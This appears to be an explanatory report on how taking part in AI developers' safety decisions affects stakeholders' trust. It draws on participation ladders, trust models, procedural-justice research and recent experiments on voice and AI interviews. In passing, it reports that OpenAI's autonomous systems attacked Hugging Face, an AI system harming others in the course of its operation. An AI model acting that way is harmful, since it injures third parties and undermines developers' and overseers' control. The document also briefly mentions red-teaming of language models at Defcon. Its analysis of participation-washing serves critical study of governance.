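# How participation in AI safety decisions affects stakeholder trust in developers

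## What counts as taking part in a safety decision, and what counts as trust?

AI developers are companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Before and after a model reaches the public, its developer makes safety decisions about how to test it, which risks to accept, which safeguards to add, and whether to release, restrict or pause it. Managers make these decisions, but staff carry them out, users depend on the result, regulators have to judge whether to step in, and members of the public may be harmed by a mistake even if they never use the product. People in planning, management and technology design have long argued that such stakeholders will trust a decision more if they have taken part in it. But "taking part" and "trust" can each mean several things, and we can often learn little about one of them from evidence about another.

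### The decisions, and who could join them

Release is the most visible safety decision, and outsiders have mostly done their testing just before it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, points out that much of the risk depends on something else, namely how developers use and govern their models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case from a recent failure. When OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the trouble arose well before there was a final version for anyone outside to test. (Apollo does this kind of testing itself, so it has a stake in the argument.) A fuller list of safety decisions therefore starts long before release:

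| Safety decision | Who could take part |
|---|---|
| Setting the limits: which risks would stop training or release | Staff; citizens on a panel; regulators, who may write limits into law |
| Choosing and running the tests | Staff; outside evaluators; users and affected groups who try to make the model misbehave; regulators |
| Continuing, changing or pausing training | Staff; outside evaluators working inside the company |
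| Using the model internally: what it may access and who monitors it | Staff; outside evaluators; security regulators |
| Adding safeguards | Staff; users; groups that the model could harm |
| Releasing, restricting or delaying the model | All of the above |
| Responding to harm after release | Users who report it; staff; regulators |

Outsiders can take part more fully in some of these decisions than in others. A citizens' panel can debate how much risk society should accept from a new model, but it can hardly review an unreleased model's permissions, because they change quickly and the developer has security reasons to keep them confidential.

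### Degrees of participation

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as citizen power and arranges it in eight rungs. It draws on federal programmes for urban renewal, poverty relief and "Model Cities". Arnstein had advised the government on the last of these, a scheme of grants for poor neighbourhoods.

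She did not regard the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on committees to engineer their support, and in therapy, they treat residents' grievances as a personal failing to cure. The third rung is informing, where information flows one way, and the fourth is consultation, where officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them. On the fifth rung, placation, a few residents sit on a board and advise while officials keep the right to decide. Residents begin to gain power on the sixth, partnership, where the two sides negotiate, share the decision, and work under rules that neither can change alone. Delegated power gives residents a majority of the seats or a veto, and under citizen control they run the programme themselves.

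Arnstein's cases illustrate the differences. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd to vote by show of hands on each part of a plan that residents had not helped to write, and offered this as proof of participation. In Denver, consultation did some good. Planners had assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping wisely because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the lessons with new credit institutions. Philadelphia's residents gained more power. They rewrote the city's terms for participation and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. No plan could go to the city council until the city's agency had settled its differences with them, although the council kept a final veto.

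The important difference is between placation and partnership. Participation up to the level of placation gives people voice, the chance to state their view to those who decide. From partnership upward, they have some decision control, which means power over the decision itself, such as a vote or a veto.

Suppose that a developer has finished a model, that its tests turned up a moderate risk of misuse, and that it must now decide whether to release. Reduced to four levels, the ladder would look like this:

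| Level | Staff | Users | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Read the test results and the launch date in a memo | Read a safety report on launch day | Receives the report, perhaps a little earlier |
| Consulted | Send objections to managers, who may overrule them | Try the model early, report faults, answer a survey on acceptable risk | Tests the model and comments; the developer decides |
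| Partner | Elect colleagues who vote on the release committee | Send representatives who negotiate the release conditions | Agrees the tests and the conditions jointly with the developer |
| In control | Hold a majority that can approve or block the release | Choose a body that makes the decision | Grants or refuses a licence |

Where testing falls on this scale depends on the evaluator's power over the release. An evaluator who studies the model for a month and then files a report is a consultant, however thorough the work, but becomes a partner if the developer has bound itself to hold the release until the evaluator is satisfied. Access does not confer this power. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's, may see a great deal and still have no vote. At OpenAI, even the access is disputed, and critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety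 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much narrower than promised.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder had limits. Neither officials nor residents form a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and hiring local people could be sincere or cynical at any level. The ladder is also difficult to apply to AI because she wrote about poor residents dealing with city hall, and the aim of their participation was clearly to gain power. Regulators are not powerless in that way, and a higher rung need not produce a safer decision, since users with a majority might well vote to release a risky model early.

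Most participation in AI seems to sit low on the ladder. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, cite two reviews of academic AI projects, one of which covered 80 research articles; in most of those, participants had no influence over the system's core objectives. Bondre, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that the upper rungs are even harder to reach with large general-purpose models, because developers build them to work everywhere, which leaves little room for any one community's knowledge, and have little incentive to share control. Projects that bring outsiders into the design, testing or governance of AI are usually called *participatory AI*, but *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a field with no shared principles. A developer that claims to have "involved the public" may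 therefore mean that it ran a survey or that it gave people a veto. It may also be participation-washing, which means presenting participation that changed nothing as evidence of legitimacy.

### What it means to trust a developer

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. In their model, how much one party trusts another depends partly on a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person, and partly on three perceptions of the other party:

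- **Ability** is skill in the matter at hand. A developer may look very able at building models and much less so at finding their dangers, and trust in the one does not carry over to the other.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Users would ask whether the developer would protect them if that cost it money.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable. A developer that promises to delay a dangerous model, and then does so, gives evidence of it.

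A person may judge a developer differently on each of the three. For example, someone may doubt that a developer cares what happens to them, but still think it is competent and sincere about its stated principles.

Mayer and colleagues also separated trust from cooperation. People can cooperate with someone they distrust if an outside power will punish any betrayal, because they are then hardly vulnerable. So the higher stakeholders climb on Arnstein's ladder, the less they need to trust the developer, since they can check its decision or stop it. A regulator that can refuse a licence may work smoothly with a company it does not trust, so its approval of a release is weak evidence of trust. Its willingness to rely on the company in matters it cannot inspect would be better evidence.

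All three factors in the model are perceptions, which can be wrong. Trustworthiness, in the sense that matters for safety, is whether the developer deserves to be relied on, whatever people believe. Participation can change how trustworthy a developer seems without changing how trustworthy it is, or the reverse. A well-publicised advisory panel might improve a developer's reputation without changing its testing. Volunteers might find a serious fault that the developer then repairs, making the AI model safer without anyone outside hearing of it.

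What people trust also matters. A user might agree with the decision to delay a model, consider the process behind it unfair, rely on the company's existing model every day, and expect the company to cut corners next time. These are separate judgements of a decision, a process, a system and a company, and a survey question about one does not measure the others. Definitions of trust differ too. Mayer and colleagues modelled one person's trust in another within an organisation, and assumed that the trusted party acts of its own will. Research on automation usually defines trust more narrowly, as people's expectation that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain.

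A process can raise trust in the people in charge, at least inside a workplace. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) studied employees for 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment). Trust in top management rose after the organisation introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. This gives some support to the idea that a better safety process could raise trust in a developer. But the employees had direct experience of the new system and it dealt with their own work, neither of which applies to most people who judge an AI company.

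Participants' trust needs to be distinguished from the trust of people who only hear that participation took place. A panel might have a hundred members, while a popular model has many millions of users. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as they gain direct experience. If that holds for companies, panel members could judge whether the developer cares about people like them. A newspaper reader could judge little more than whether the developer seemed to keep its word, and even then would have to trust someone else's account of the panel.

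### A benefit often promised and seldom tested

Birhane and colleagues (2022) observed in *Power to the People?* that interest in participatory AI rests partly on the belief that it leads to trustworthy AI, while it remains unclear what participation should accomplish. That belief is common in official and charitable guidance. Kallina and colleagues analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. Sixteen organisations recommended involving stakeholders to increase public understanding and trust, fewer than the 26 that hoped to rebalance power and the 26 that hoped to understand a system's social setting better. The "understanding and trust" category is loose, since it includes the hope that people who understand AI better will calibrate their trust, which for some systems would mean trusting them less.

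In *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman writes that "people trust processes they understand and influence", without citing a source there. Elsewhere in the brief she cites supporting research, including work on environmental programmes in which technical advisers for residents raised public confidence in projects. However, this research comes from public programmes, many of which have a legal duty to consult, and Gilman does not count technology companies' advisory councils as public participation. In *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, Partnership on AI addresses companies directly and promises them trust, stronger consumer relationships and wider adoption, also without citing a study.

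Few developers seem to involve stakeholders in order to build public trust. In a survey of 130 AI practitioners, Kallina and colleagues found that 14% gave public trust as a reason for involving stakeholders, compared with 58% who wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% said that their system affected it. Based on practitioners' answers, the researchers rated the contribution of current practice to public understanding and trust as "very low", but they did not survey the public. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and it covered commercial AI in general rather than the few companies that train the most powerful models.

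*Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton's review of 95 projects from around the world, is the most direct attempt to connect participation with trust in AI. It calls the relationship between participation and the trustworthiness of AI systems "complex and unproven" and reports very little literature on how participatory methods affect trust in practice. The researchers searched in English and Spanish for a varied set of examples, and just over half of the projects came from North America and Europe, so they cannot show how common any practice is.

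Their contribution is to break participation down into shared tasks, the pieces of development work that outsiders and developers do together, and to ask what each side gains:

- When outsiders help to choose training data, they learn why the developers selected it, and the developers end up with data better suited to the setting.
- When they help to select and train a model, they learn what it optimises, and the developers can tune it to the people who will use it.
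- When they audit a model, they learn how often it goes wrong and in what ways, and the developers hear which outputs are unacceptable.
- For decisions about whether to adopt a system, the task closest to a release decision, the review lists only what participants learn.

Taking part in a safety decision can change how much participants trust a developer, through what they learn, and how trustworthy the developer is, through what it improves. Magana Arango and Shilton expect the change in trust to stay mostly with those who took part and to reach the wider public only indirectly, which makes participation alone an inefficient way to build trust. They put more weight on making developers more trustworthy.

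The scheme is a reasoned argument about systems. It does not measure anyone's trust or address trust in companies. It also leaves open whether knowing more about the risks makes people trust a system more or less. At the 2023 Defcon security conference, the US government invited experts and other participants to provoke errors in large language models. A volunteer who did this easily would have learned much more about the risks, and quite possibly trusted the models less as a result.

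## Why would taking part make people trust a decision more?

Suppose that a developer invites some users to comment on a new model before release, and that these users later trust the release decision more than other people do. Their trust could have risen for at least six reasons:

- They expected a better decision because they could influence it (control).
- The invitation showed that the developer respected them (standing).
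- They could not judge the developer's motives, so they judged its procedure instead (fairness as a substitute for knowledge).
- They saw the evidence for themselves (direct checking).
- They valued the result because they had helped to make it (ownership).
- They reasoned that a careless developer would not have risked letting them in (signalling).

Some of these mechanisms would raise trust even if the developer ignored every comment, so it matters which ones apply. The first three come from research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was made rather than of its outcome. Most of this research concerns courts, police forces and workplaces, and it more often measures perceived fairness or acceptance of a decision than trust.

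### Control

The research began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who classified procedures by what the people in a dispute can control. They distinguished decision control from process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, explains how people can have different amounts of each. People who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse a settlement. In an idealised adversarial trial they run their own cases and the judge decides, and in an autocratic procedure an investigator controls both the process and the decision.

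Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them. The descriptions avoided words such as "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts work differently, but people in Asian countries tended to split between the adversarial procedure and mediation.

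Thibaut and Walker argued that people care about procedures because fair ones produce fair outcomes. If you have to let someone else decide, you can at least make sure they hear your side, and you then expect a better decision. According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), this early work also showed that fair procedures improve people's opinion of whoever made the decision, an attitude closer to trust in a developer. A biosecurity specialist who presents her test results before a release might trust the decision because she expects the results to affect the safeguards.

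On this account, voice should help only if it comes early enough to matter and people believe it could change something. Two experiments by Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), reported in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, fit this account. Voice made less difference to people's view of a procedure when they depended heavily on the authority, which the researchers attribute to such people assuming that the authority may not consider their views. Makkai and Braithwaite's study of regulated organisations, *Procedural Justice* (1996), also fits. Of the several aspects of fairness it examined, including consistency and impartiality, only control was associated with changes in compliance. Organisations complied better as their chief executives came to feel that they had some control over enforcement. This is a correlation, however, and an executive can comply with a regulator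 without trusting it.

### Standing

People also seem to want a hearing for reasons that control does not easily explain. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to reduce the load on its courts by sending smaller car-accident claims to arbitration, where the parties got a short, informal hearing and could reject the result. Eligible cases took longer to finish, and the share that ended in private settlement fell from 92% to 45%. When researchers asked litigants what they had wanted, the most common answer was to tell their side of the story, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning or saving money. These litigants had also chosen hearings over settlements, which makes it less likely that they were just giving a noble-sounding reason in a survey.

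Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed an explanation in 1988, the group-value model. As Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) summarise its premise, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they judge their status in a group by how its representatives treat them. When an authority listens to people, they take it as a sign that they are full members whose views count. They therefore consider the procedure fair, whatever the decision, and think better of the authority.

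Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, tested whether these judgments about the relationship could explain the effect of voice. They measured whether people thought the other party treated them with dignity (status recognition), meant well (trust in benevolence) and went by the facts (neutrality). In one study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute and rated how it was handled. In the other, American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary dispute. The researchers checked whether voice was still linked to how fair a procedure seemed after they allowed for the three judgments. In both studies, the judgments appeared to explain the link.

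The result is hard to apply to trust because one of the three judgments is itself a form of trust. In this model, people find a procedure fair partly because they already think the authority means well. A single survey cannot show that fair procedures create trust, because it cannot establish which comes first.

The model makes two predictions that the control account does not. Voice should help even when it cannot change anything, and it should help less when the authority does not belong to a group that people care about. *Reactions to outgroup authorities' decisions* (Ståhl et al., 2008) cites several studies in which fair procedures had only a modest influence when the authority came from another group. This could be a problem for AI developers. An engineer at Google probably cares whether Google regards her as a valued colleague, but a person who uses a chatbot to write emails may not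 feel that he belongs to any group the company represents, in which case he would learn little about his social standing from being treated with respect.

### Voice before a decision, after it, or not at all

Ordinary consultation cannot separate the effects of control and standing, because people who speak before a decision gain both some influence and some respect. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated them by letting some people speak only when it was too late to affect the decision. In their experiment, 179 undergraduates worked on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Within each group, the researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

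Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who had no say. Relevant information also raised ratings. Students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

The gap between late voice and no voice is the evidence for standing, because late comments could not change the decision. The further gap between early and late voice probably reflects some standing as well as control, since asking people for their opinion once the matter is settled is less respectful than asking them in time.

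A user whom the developer consults after launch is in a similar position to the students who spoke late. She might well consider the process fairer than if nobody had asked her, but less fair than if she had been asked before the developer decided on the release. It is less clear whether she would trust the developer more, because the students rated fairness rather than trust, had little reason to suspect the experimenter of anything, and faced no serious harm from a badly chosen goal.

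### Objections to the standing account

One objection is that respect and good outcomes are hard to tell apart. An authority that treats you with dignity is also more likely to give you what you are due, so you may welcome its respect for practical reasons. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested this in El Salvador, where people evaluated their government and a procedure for seeking redress for rights violations. Trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness both through what people expected to receive and through their relationship with the authority. This weakens the evidence from Lind, Tyler and Huo's surveys, which cannot rule out that the three judgments stood in for expected outcomes. It weakens the evidence from the 1990 experiment less, because late voice helped there even though it could not improve the outcome. The most defensible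 version of the standing account is therefore that respect matters in addition to control.

The political scientist James Gibson raised a different objection in 1989, that people find an institution's procedures fair because they already consider it legitimate. In an American survey, he found that perceived fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.42, and legitimacy with acceptance of decisions at 0.15. The association between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory predicted this. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, fairness and acceptance should correlate at about 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06.

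MacCoun finds this reply convincing and considers it almost certain that causation runs in both directions. However, the calculation does not help to decide between them, because the expected correlation would also be 0.42 × 0.15 if legitimacy came first and produced both perceived fairness and acceptance. Later work shows that Gibson's direction is a real possibility. Brockner and Bianchi (*In the Eyes of the Beholder?*, 2010) gave people identical information about a procedure, and those with a more trusting disposition rated it as fairer. So if a survey found that users who consider a developer's consultation fair also trust the developer, the reason might only be that some users are more trusting than others.

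The evidence that feelings about procedure affect what people do is stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. MacCoun describes a study of civil cases in federal courts in nine American states, where litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with perceived fairness (a coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). In a Californian study of encounters with legal authorities, by contrast, trust in the authorities predicted whether people accepted the outcome (0.46) much better than whether they complied with it (0.12). The researchers attributed this to fear of punishment, which can also make people comply. Both studies support the view that procedure matters, but neither shows that it matters because of standing.

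Finally, fair treatment may count for little when people are morally certain of the right answer. In a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague, people given independent evidence that a defendant was innocent judged his conviction unfair even when the trial had been fair. MacCoun doubts that people hold such moral views more strongly than litigants hold views of their own cases, and litigants respond to fair procedure even when they lose. Still, a developer cannot count on a respectful meeting to win over an employee who believes the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

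If the standing account is even partly right, people who respond to a hearing regardless of its influence are easy to manipulate, as MacCoun's review emphasises. A developer could gain acceptance by listening politely and changing nothing, at least until people noticed that their input had no influence and resented it, which is known as the frustration effect.

### Fairness as a substitute for knowledge

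Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos developed another explanation, fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people who submit to an authority risk exploitation and so want to know whether it is honest. They usually cannot find out, and they often cannot judge its decisions either, because they do not know how it treated similar cases. But they can see whether it listened to them and explained itself, so they use the fairness of the procedure as a rough guide to the authority's trustworthiness and interpret its later decisions accordingly.

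This suggests that procedure should matter most when people know least about the authority. *When do we need procedural fairness?* (Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind, 1998) reports two experiments that varied what people knew about an authority's trustworthiness. Without that information, people reacted more favourably to the authority's decisions when the procedure was fair. The procedure made less difference when they already knew whether they could trust the authority. We would not expect this if procedures mattered only as a sign of people's standing, since a boss you know to be honest can still insult you by not asking for your opinion.

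Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker, though it includes measures of trust. Under a Dutch programme called Fair Tracks, officials telephoned citizens who had filed a complaint or were about to receive bad news, and discussed the problem with them. *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens' Reactions* (Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind, 2014) examined several hundred such cases. Citizens who felt more fairly treated also trusted the government more, and the effects of fair treatment were stronger when the decision went against them. But the researchers compared citizens who had perceived the calls differently, so generally trusting people could have rated both fairness and the government highly. They also proposed a single measure of fairness that combined politeness, being listened to and the competence of officials, so a high score could reflect an official's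 competence rather than the citizen having a say.

Most users of an AI model are in the position the theory describes. They cannot tell whether a developer ran the right tests or interpreted them honestly, so a visibly fair process might strongly influence their trust. It should matter less as they learn about the developer's record. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, for example, someone who concluded that the company could not control its models had less reason to infer anything from a new consultation.

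### Direct checking

Participants in a safety decision may also learn about the risks. This matters more for developers than for many of the authorities above, because a safety decision is partly a question of fact. Thibaut and Walker thought that an investigator should handle conflicts about the truth, while the parties should argue out conflicts of interest. In their experiments, adversarial presentation gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts. MacCoun doubts that the two types of conflict separate so neatly, and a release decision involves both, because it depends on the facts about how easily a model helps a novice hacker and on a judgment about how much of that help society should accept. A procedure in which everyone argues their own case might therefore seem fairer and still produce a worse estimate of the danger.

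An evaluator with access to the model can run tests and compare the results directly with the developer's claims. The evaluator then doesn't need to trust the developer about what was tested. If the results match the claims, the evaluator also has better grounds for believing the developer's other claims, including some that nobody outside can check.

Unlike control or standing, direct checking can lower trust as easily as raise it. It may have lowered trust among any Defcon volunteers who broke the models easily. If participants' trust rises by the same amount whatever they find, they are probably responding to something other than the evidence. Direct checking requires access and enough skill to use it, but not influence over the release.

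### Ownership

People tend to overvalue things they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) called this the "IKEA effect". In their experiments, people who had assembled storage boxes or folded paper figures would pay more for them than other people would. The effect disappeared when the makers failed to finish the object or took it apart.

People may not respond to a release policy as they do to a storage box, but the idea predicts that participants should become attached to the particular parts they worked on, and more attached the more effort they put in. Users who helped write a model's rules on medical advice would defend those rules but have no special regard for its rules on computer security. If the developer later dropped their work, their added trust should fade. Participants therefore need real influence over at least part of the result to feel ownership.

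Trust that comes from attachment to something one helped make is also a poor guide to safety, because people may become attached to bad safeguards as well as good ones. An outside evaluator who designs a test with the developer could become less willing to admit that the test is useless.

### Signalling

Giving outsiders power over a decision can signal that a developer is careful, because a careless developer would have more to lose by it. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signalling in the 1970s. He showed that employers could learn something about job applicants from their education, even if it taught the applicants nothing, provided that less able people found it harder to complete. Similarly, suppose that a developer gives an outside evaluator the right to delay a release. A careful developer expects to pass most tests and loses little by the offer, whereas a careless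 one expects damaging delays and would rather not make it. People who see the offer can therefore infer that the developer is more likely to be careful, and they should revise their opinion more if careless developers rarely make such offers.

An online comment form doesn't show that a developer is trustworthy, since any developer can host one and ignore the comments. If the law required every developer to admit evaluators, admitting them wouldn't show that a particular company was trustworthy either, though the evaluators might still find out a great deal. Even a voluntary offer that could expose an unsafe model is ambiguous, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless would expect to pass and would gladly make the offer.

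### Which mechanisms could work for whom

The entries below follow from how each mechanism works, and are not measurements of trust in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Staff | Users | Regulators | Real influence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Plausible while managers can still change course | Weak for one user among millions, stronger for elected representatives | Plausible, but legal powers also reduce the need for trust | Yes, or at least a belief in it |
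| Standing | Strong, since the company is their own group | Weak unless they care about the company's regard | Weak, since the regulator is itself an authority | No |
| Fairness as a substitute for knowledge | Weaker, since they know their managers | Strong, since few can judge the tests | Weaker where they can inspect records | No, as long as the procedure seems fair |
| Direct checking | Plausible for those who see the results | Limited to those with skill and access | Plausible with technical staff and access | No |
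| Ownership | Plausible for those who write tests or safeguards | Limited to those whose ideas the developer adopts | Possible if they write standards with the developer, at a cost to their independence | Yes, over part of the result |
| Signalling | Weaker, since they know the company from inside | Plausible, even for those who only hear of the offer | Plausible if the developer had a choice | Yes |

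Of all stakeholders, staff most resemble the people in workplace studies of procedural justice, and they have the most to lose from unfair treatment. Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, argue that unfair procedures reduce trust particularly when an authority has a lot of power over people, as an employer does. Past experience also affects how staff respond to a fair procedure. Across five studies, Brockner, Bianchi, Van den Bos and a colleague found that employees who distrusted management responded especially well when a fair procedure came with a favourable outcome. If a developer's staff have seen managers overrule safety concerns, inviting them to comment might achieve little until a comment leads to a delay.

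Even fewer of these mechanisms apply to the wider public. Control, direct checking and ownership work mainly on the people who take part. Someone who reads about an evaluator's veto in the news can treat it as a signal or as a sign of a fair procedure, but has not checked anything or contributed to the decision. Standing might also affect that person's trust if the participants seemed to represent people like them.

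## What have experiments with algorithms and AI found?

A few researchers have studied the fairness of procedures in which software makes or shapes a decision, such as which charity receives donated food or which online worker qualifies for better-paid tasks. Their studies are closer to AI than the research on courts and workplaces, but no participants helped a developer make a safety decision. Most of the researchers measured how fair people found a decision rather than whether they trusted whoever was responsible for it.

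### Being heard and hearing others

In a consultation, people usually both give their own views and learn what others think. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, separated the two in an experiment with 181 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone voted on three proposals: to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to give domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones.

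About half of the participants had already talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes in an earlier phase of the study. It asked spoken questions about their lives, their jobs and the three topics, and followed up on their answers. After voting, about half of those interviewed and about half of those not interviewed saw a chart of the interviewees. A language model had estimated each interviewee's support for the proposal from their transcript, and the chart arranged people by that estimate. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each for a person with low, medium and high estimated support. They could read about each person's life and hear recordings of them describing relevant experiences.

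In one experiment, researchers told every participant that the vote had gone against them. They wanted to study what political scientists call losers' consent, which is whether people on the losing side still accept a decision as legitimate.

Participants rated three statements about whether they trusted the legitimacy of the votes, thought the votes were well-informed, and would hesitate to rely on the same process for other issues. The survey therefore measured trust in a process and its results, but not trust in the researchers or in the company whose models did the interviewing.

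Seeing other people's views and experiences raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01), a fairly large effect for this kind of study. It also raised people's sense that they understood how the decisions were made, by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the decisions rose less, by 0.34, and the evidence for that increase was weaker (p = 0.06). Viewers' support for the proposals barely changed, so they had not simply adopted the opposing view.

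Giving an interview made people feel more heard (0.51), and they reported learning more about the topics. But it did not significantly raise trust (0.19, interval −0.11 to 0.50) or most other outcomes.

The answers to individual questions suggest why. The researchers measured feeling heard with three statements, but people's answers to them were not closely correlated. The interview greatly increased agreement with "I felt heard during this process" but had no significant effect on whether people thought their input was valuable. Seeing others' views increased how valuable people thought their input was but had no significant effect on whether they felt heard. So it seems that people can feel that someone listened to them without believing that it made any difference, and that trust in this experiment was more closely related to believing it made a difference than to feeling listened to.

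This result is less encouraging for voice than the 1990 goal-setting experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which students rated a procedure as fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to affect the goal. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because Lind's measured fairness and Fulay's measured trust, and all of Fulay's participants voted, so even the comparison group had a say. The listener in Fulay's study was also software. If a hearing works by showing people that an authority respects them, as the group-value model holds, a conversation with software may not have that effect.

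### Why the interview may have weakened the effect

The 0.71 figure needs care, because it does not apply to everyone who saw the chart. Leaving aside adjustments for age, politics and other characteristics, the researchers' statistical model for trust was:

trust = baseline + 0.19 × interview + 0.71 × views − 0.53 × (interview × views)

"Interview" equals 1 for people who gave an interview and 0 for everyone else, and "views" equals 1 for people who saw the chart and 0 for everyone else. The last term, called an interaction, therefore applies only to people who did both. Seeing others' views added 0.71 for people who had not given an interview and 0.71 − 0.53, or about 0.18, for people who had.

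The table shows the sum of the coefficients for each group, in standard deviations above or below the group that neither gave an interview nor saw the chart.

| Group | People | Trust in the process | Felt heard | Willing to abide by the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview only | 48 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Others' views only | 44 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Both | 42 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

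People who did the interview and saw the chart felt the most heard, but the boost to their trust in the process was only about half as large as for people who just saw the chart. Fulay and colleagues tentatively suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted more strongly when the decision went against them, which would resemble the frustration effect.

However, people who gave an interview but did not see the chart also lost every vote, and their trust was no lower than the comparison group's. If investment alone made losing worse, we might expect their trust to be lower too. Perhaps losing only reduced trust when people could see their own story on the screen beside a result that did not reflect it. Or the chart itself may have annoyed them. Only people with an interview transcript could see the model's guess about their own opinion, and across the three proposals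 that guess put them on the wrong side about 18% of the time.

Recruitment could also have affected the results. The researchers invited interviewees back for the vote and found new people for the other two groups, so the interviewees had all agreed to an hour-long first session and a return visit. They may have differed from the newcomers in patience or in what they expected from the study. Comparing people who saw the chart with people who did not is safer, because the comparison can be made within each set of recruits.

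The interaction may also be smaller than estimated, or absent. Its 90% interval runs from −0.95 to −0.11. The researchers tested interactions for 18 outcomes and found two below the usual 5% threshold, trust (p = 0.04) and learning about the topics (p = 0.01), when about one would be expected by chance. The gain of 0.18 among interviewees is also uncertain. The estimate for people without an interview had a margin of ±0.30, and if the margin for the 90 interviewees was similar, their gain cannot be distinguished from zero. These results don't establish that interviewing users does harm, though a developer could reasonably conclude that interviewing them may not be enough.

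The main result is also troubling, because viewers came to trust the legitimacy of votes that had played no part in the outcome. The researchers had fixed every decision in advance, and they made the chart match by showing each viewer a selection of real interviewees who leaned towards the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw interviewees whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while opponents saw a group that averaged 63. In follow-up interviews, one participant who had not seen the chart called the process rigged. Another, who had seen it, rightly suspected that the percentages were not real, but stopped doubting them after hearing their own recording, which convinced them that the profiles were genuine.

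This was a legitimate experimental method, but a developer could use it for participation-washing. The developer could select sincere comments from real users that lean towards a decision it has already made, publish them, and gain trust without letting anyone influence the decision.

### Power over the result

Fulay's participants had no real power, although they may have thought that their votes counted. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave people control over an outcome. They had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide goods in a laboratory using Spliddit, a website that divides things according to mathematical definitions of fairness. The researchers' interface explained which standards of fairness the algorithm met and showed what people had entered beside what each received. Each group could then discuss the division and change it.

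Explaining the standards did not make the division seem fairer. Showing the inputs and results raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Being able to change the division consistently improved perceived fairness. Participants found out for themselves that any division had drawbacks, moved goods around to suit their circumstances, and liked having people rather than software make the decision.

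It is hard to say how much of the improvement in this study came from control itself. The groups also talked to each other, and they could keep adjusting the division until they had one they preferred, so the result may have seemed fairer because it was better for them. Each group also had only about three members, so each member could have a large say. A user who can change the settings of her own chatbot is in a similar position, but a user who takes part in a consultation about whether to release the chatbot shares the decision with a great many people and cannot try out the alternatives.

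Information had little effect here but a large one in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. One difference is that their chart let viewers hear other people explain how a policy would affect their lives, whereas Spliddit's users read about rules and numbers. Neither team tested whether this difference explains the results, and Fulay's team could not tell which part of the display caused the effect. If the difference does explain them, a developer's safety report full of thresholds and test scores might build less trust than an account of what testers found and why they disagreed.

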